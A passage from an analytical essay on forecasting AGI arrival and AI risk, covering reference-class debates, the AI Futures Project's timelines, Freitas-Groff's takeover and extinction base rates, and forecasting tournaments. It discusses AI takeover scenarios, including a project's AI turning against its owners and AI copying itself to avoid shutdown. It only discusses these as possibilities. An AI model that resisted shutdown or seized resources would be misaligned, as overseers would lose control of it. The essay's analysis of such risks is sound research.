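Yudkowsky objected in late 2021 that comparisons with biology had never been a good way to predict when AGI would arrive. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the needs of one are a poor guide to the needs of the other. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have expected AGI as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. The computation required also depends on which algorithms people have discovered. Cotra had allowed for some of this by assuming that algorithms would improve and by spreading her estimate over several biological comparisons. Whether that was enough depends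 on how closely training an AI resembles what brains or evolution did, and calling her method an "inside view" or an "outside view" doesn't help to answer that.

### Replies to Kokotajlo

Several readers agreed that people misuse the terms but wanted to keep them. One defined an outside view as reasoning from statistics or past cases without a causal model of the thing being predicted or judged. Most of the first list fits that definition. For example, if a stranger hands you a flyer about a secret cancer cure, you can dismiss it without knowing any medicine, because nearly all such flyers are wrong. By that definition, even the anti-weirdness heuristic uses a reference class, that of weird-sounding claims. Another reader described the contrast between outside and inside views as one between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms.

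Kokotajlo answered that almost any reasoning looks like reference class forecasting if you stretch the idea far enough, and that he could regroup his lists in other ways that made as much sense. He also pointed out that Tetlock's research did not test the anti-weirdness heuristic. The reader who had defended the heuristic conceded that the tournament forecasters had probably almost never used it. Yudkowsky's hemlock example relied on a real difference between patterns and mechanisms. But knowing which of the two a forecast uses doesn't help much in deciding how far to trust it, since Flyvbjerg's 252 transport projects and a hunch about flyers are both patterns.

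The same reader gave a case where he thought the old term was useful. Some people had argued that AI reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. He noticed that other experts had already made the insect comparison. Hans Moravec did so around 1990, and in 1998 Nick Bostrom applied it to the AI of the 1970s. That was a reason to suspect that the comparison is easy to make and hard to check. Another reader thought Bostrom had been joking. The warning is sensible, but it can also be stated in Kokotajlo's vocabulary, as an analogy with a few earlier claims.

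Others said that misuse is no reason to drop a word. If people trust outside views too much, someone should tell them so, and saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would remind them that there are many. Kokotajlo replied that he objected to lumping the methods together, which a shared name encourages. He did not think one list was overrated and the other underrated. He later called a more moderate version of his advice "very sensible" but stood by the original. Nobody had counted how people used the terms, so both sides were relying on their own conversations.

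Yudkowsky doubted that a ban would work. He expected people to keep picking whichever class gave the answer they wanted and to call it "reference class forecasting". He would reserve that name for cases that pass his similarity test and call the rest analogy. Kokotajlo thought the longer name would still help, because it prompts listeners to ask which class the speaker chose and why it is the best one. Their questions make a bad choice easier to see, but they don't settle the argument. Hanson and taw had named their classes, and their exchange with Yudkowsky still turned into reference class tennis.

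### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Kokotajlo now forecasts AI with the AI Futures Project. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story about the next few years, based on trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

The group's 2026 updates show Kokotajlo using several of his methods. One of the milestones they forecast is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it to write code. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He based the change partly on trend extrapolation, because the length of the coding tasks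 AI could complete was doubling faster than he had thought. He also relied on something closer to intuition when a new model impressed him and he lowered the length of task he thought an automated coder must handle from three years of human work to one.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simple extrapolation in August. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed multiple minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff had suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would shorten the wait to 15 months and move the date to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because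 researchers he respected thought growth was slower, so deference to them accounts for much of the six-month difference.

The latest forecast came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At roughly that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. In Kokotajlo's terms, they combined these methods:

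| Method | What the forecasters used | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Trend extrapolation | Reported gains in the productivity of AI company staff | Mid-2028 |
| Trend extrapolation | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Trend extrapolation | Productivity gain per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
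| Model | A simple model by Davidson of AI improving AI | During 2027 |
| Model | The group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The forecasters relied on METR for the key measurement and reached their final probabilities by judgement. None of the methods in the table is reference class forecasting. The closeness of the dates is weaker support than agreement among six separate methods would be, because several use evidence from one company. The group's own model had also just failed a test. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The forecasters kept the runs that matched what had happened, but could not establish why the model had been wrong.

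By the end of 2026 there had been 70 failed years. With *f* at 1/300 and calendar-year trials, Davidson's formula therefore gives a 1/370 chance of AGI in 2027, or about 0.3%. The AI Futures Project's figure is at least a hundred times higher because it takes into account how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, which Davidson deliberately left out.

Critics of the November forecast mostly argued about mechanisms. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointed out that METR had measured progress in AI research, and that AI might master this work but still lack the data to match experts in other fields. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

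A forecaster who would rather defer to others has to decide whom to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The comparison covers a single period of rapid progress, so it doesn't show whom to trust if progress slows.

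## Which reference class suits the risk from AI?

Forecasting how dangerous AGI would be is a separate problem from forecasting when it will arrive. Humanity has never gone extinct, so any base rate for human extinction has to come from other events. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected dozens of candidate reference classes and worked out what each would imply for AI more capable than people.

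He looked at human extinction and at takeover, which he measured as the share of humanity's available resources that AI would control. For each reference class he averaged several measurements, using weights he chose by judgement. When he combined the classes, he gave the most weight to the arrival of a more capable species, followed by known threats of extinction. He gave much less weight to inventions, governments and companies, current AI systems and faulty products. He called the work rough and meant the results as starting points for people to adjust.

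The table shows what three of the classes imply for the chance of extinction within 50 years.

| Reference class | Lowest and highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Known extinction risks | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

### The arrival of a more capable species

About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived. If AI affects us as we affected them, the base rate is 50%. But Freitas-Groff wanted to know what newly intelligent species do on average, and humans are only one of them. There are eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knew, only humans had caused other species to die out. The average for a great ape is therefore 50% ÷ 8 = 6.25%. If all 450 or so primate species count as intelligent, the average falls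 to 50% ÷ 450 = 0.11%.

He also had to allow for speed, since humans took thousands of years to do this damage. If AI worked at the pace of a biological species, it would cause almost no extinctions in its first 50 years. If its pace depended on how much computation it performs, it could do as much damage in those 50 years as humans did over thousands. He gave weight to both possibilities.

Freitas-Groff favours this class partly because people who worry about AI already use it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, compared our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on us. The class can also be used to test the common argument that any intelligent agent will tend to protect itself and acquire resources. If that is true of AI, it should also be true of intelligent animals.

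However, hunting and disease killed many of those animals, and AI might threaten people in quite different ways. People also design AI, whereas mammoths had no influence on how humans evolved. Freitas-Groff quotes another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, who pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. This example supports averaging over the other apes. But if the worry is an AI that surpasses us by as much as we surpass chimpanzees, the record of chimpanzees is irrelevant, and the 50% figure is closer to the right comparison.

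### Known extinction risks

AI also belongs among the things that people have argued could end humanity, such as asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Freitas-Groff used only threats whose risk researchers had estimated from some kind of data. The highest estimate was about 1.1 in 100,000 a year, or 0.056% over 50 years, for a terrorist attack with a biological weapon that kills all 8 billion people.

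The main argument for this class is that killing nearly everyone at about the same time is very hard, whatever the cause. The main argument against it is that an AI pursuing a goal might look for survivors, unlike an asteroid. The historical record may also understate the natural risks on the list, because people can only study the history of a planet on which they survived. Freitas-Groff thought the class probably gives too low a figure for AI, but that the figure could be too high because scientists understand how a large asteroid could cause extinction better than they understand how AI could.

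### Counting inventions that never caused extinction

Freitas-Groff's third class contains inventions that a reasonable person at the time might have feared would wipe out humanity. He thought AI belonged in this class more obviously than in any other. None of these inventions caused extinction, so the estimated risk depends on how many there were and on what the forecaster assumed before counting them.

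He started from an assumption that statisticians call a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. It works as if the forecaster had already seen half an extinction and half a survival, so before any evidence the chance is 50%. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions:

chance of extinction from the next one = 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

The same history can be counted as ten inventions, which gives 0.5 ÷ 11 = 4.5%, or as eighty, which gives 0.5 ÷ 81 = 0.6%. Freitas-Groff got about 5% when he grouped inventions into broad categories and 0.6% when he counted them one by one. Nothing in the history of technology shows whether a new kind of bomb should count as a separate trial or as a repeat of an earlier one.

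The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Laplace's rule, which Davidson rejected for the arrival of AGI, gives 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), or 8.3% after ten inventions. Ten survivals alone rule out only risks above about 37% per invention, since at that risk humanity would still survive all ten about 1% of the time. Eighty survivals rule out risks above about 5.6% by the same standard. Freitas-Groff suggested treating his estimate as an upper bound, because it ignores everything else we know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

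### The overall range

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were combined. Their ordinary mean was about 4%, but their geometric mean, which gives very small estimates much more influence, was about 0.03%. For example, the ordinary mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric mean is 0.1%.

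The estimates for takeover ranged from 5 to 60%, with averages of 16 to 26%. They are higher than the estimates for extinction because AI could control resources without killing anyone. People use about half of the world's land, yet most other species still exist. The takeover estimate also draws on the power of governments and companies, which are in some ways more intelligent than any one person. US government spending, for example, equals about 44% of the country's economic output. The 5 to 60% is therefore mostly an expected share of resources, not the chance of a disaster, and some of AI's control could benefit people. Freitas-Groff expected the risk of a permanent loss of human power to lie between his figures for extinction and takeover.

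He also answered the complaint that this kind of exercise ends in reference class tennis. He argued that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results still indicates a reasonable range. Listing the classes also shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For instance, anyone who expects AI to be very dangerous probably gives a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals.

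That last point is his best, because it shifts the dispute from the number to the choice of comparison. The range is less helpful, since its top is about 1,700 times its bottom and nobody can narrow it without deciding which comparison is apt.

### Normal technology or new species

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" that acts on its own and may become superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they instead compared AI with electricity and the internet. They called AI "normal" to make that objection, and they used the word even for technologies that changed the world, as those two did.

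In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) argue that people and organisations, more than AI's abilities, will limit how fast the technology changes society. They want a broad set of defences against AI's risks. Making AI systems share human aims is only one of these defences, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. If they are right about the pace, people should have time to build such defences.

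A critic on LessWrong granted in *AI is not normal technology* that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but objected that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because humans also spread slowly relative to a mammoth's lifespan, yet they did not belong in the same class as earlier predators.

In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI starting to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously, though he doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. This condition makes his position easier to defend, but it leaves out the case that worries people most. Someone who expects rapid self-improvement could accept everything he says about electricity and still be alarmed.

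In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, asked a panel to rate how much AI will have affected society by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that AI experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact would match that of electricity, 24% that it would match agriculture and 11% that it would match the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Few of these forecasters put all their probability on one comparison, though the scale measures the size of the change and not the harm.

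### Hanson's trends and Shapira's bomb

In a later blog post, Hanson used several precedents to argue against alarm. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who thinks AI may well cause human extinction, quotes the post at length in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. Hanson now predicted from his growth modes that the economy would start doubling every few months or faster sometime in the next few centuries, probably because of AI. He expected the change to take about a decade, which he considered "plenty of time" for ordinary testing to reveal that an AI system was not doing what its owners wanted.

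He also compared AI with large organisations, which are far more capable than any individual but remain tolerable because they compete with each other. He noted that people had feared mass automation about every thirty years since at least the 1930s and had been wrong each time. For AI to wipe out humanity, he argued, one small project would have to make a discovery, keep it from everyone else, outgrow the rest of the world and turn against its owners before they noticed. He knew of no case in which one tiny part of the world had suddenly destroyed the rest.

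Shapira replied with a thought experiment in which the United States accidentally drops a 100-megaton nuclear weapon on New York. To judge whether it would kill everyone on Earth, he would work out the effects of the blast and of losing the region's economy. It would not reassure him that past economic transitions had taken much longer than a few minutes. He asked what rule a forecaster should use to decide when to trust a trend, and suspected that people first work out the mechanism and then cite whichever trends agree with it. He thought the other precedents failed as well, because AI will be much more intelligent than any company, and because the danger begins only once AI reaches roughly human ability, which earlier machines never came close to.

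Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira had offered no other basis for estimating how fast things would change and had only appealed to uncertainty. He also accused Shapira of assuming the conclusion. An AI far ahead of every rival might outwit its owners, Hanson argued, but that did not explain how it got so far ahead without anyone stopping it.

The bomb example does show that forecasters shouldn't rely on a trend when a mechanism clearly breaks it. But physicists know how much energy a bomb releases, and governments have tested hundreds of them. Nobody understands a future AI's rise to power nearly as well. Shapira's forecast depends on claims that Hanson disputes, including that fairly simple designs for a vastly more capable AI exist and that researchers are close to finding one.

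### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to settle such disagreements by having 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity debate their predictions. They forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, answered many short-term questions, and could earn money by persuading others. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the institute also rewarded people for predicting one another's answers.

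The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. Few people changed their minds, according to the institute's announcement, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, since they faced little risk of soon being proved wrong.

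The experts were not a typical sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out. Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how a question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. One of its staff expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the risks.

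In spring 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who spent eight weeks reading and debating. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, by the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but they started from different reference classes. The sceptics relied on how slowly the world usually changes. The worried group began with the arrival of more intelligent species, which had often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

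### Why errors about speed do not settle the risk

By September 2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. It reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
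|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Neither beat a simple extension of current trends. People who did well on these questions were no more or less likely to think that AI would cause extinction.

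The errors on AI still count against the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, and superforecasters have moved. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047 in the institute's spring 2026 survey, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. But the two sides of the 2023 study had never disagreed much about whether powerful AI would come by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, a rough division gives the chance that it would do so by 2100 once built:

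sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 = 0.13%

worried group: 20% ÷ 0.88 = 23%

Even if the sceptics became certain that powerful AI would arrive, their estimate would barely rise.

An earlier arrival could matter more than this calculation suggests, because it leaves less time to prepare. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

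| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk by 2100 five times as high. These figures do not concern extinction, but multiplying the 2023 sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by five would raise it to only 0.6%.

The sceptics might have to go further. They gave AI a 30% chance of causing extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%. They expected people to remain the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the worried group expected AI to take over that role by 2045. If the sceptics are wrong about that date too, some of that 30% risk falls in this century.

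The risk of extinction from AI depends on things that a mathematics test does not measure. The groups disagreed about how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to a question this good to close only about one point of the 20-point gap between them.
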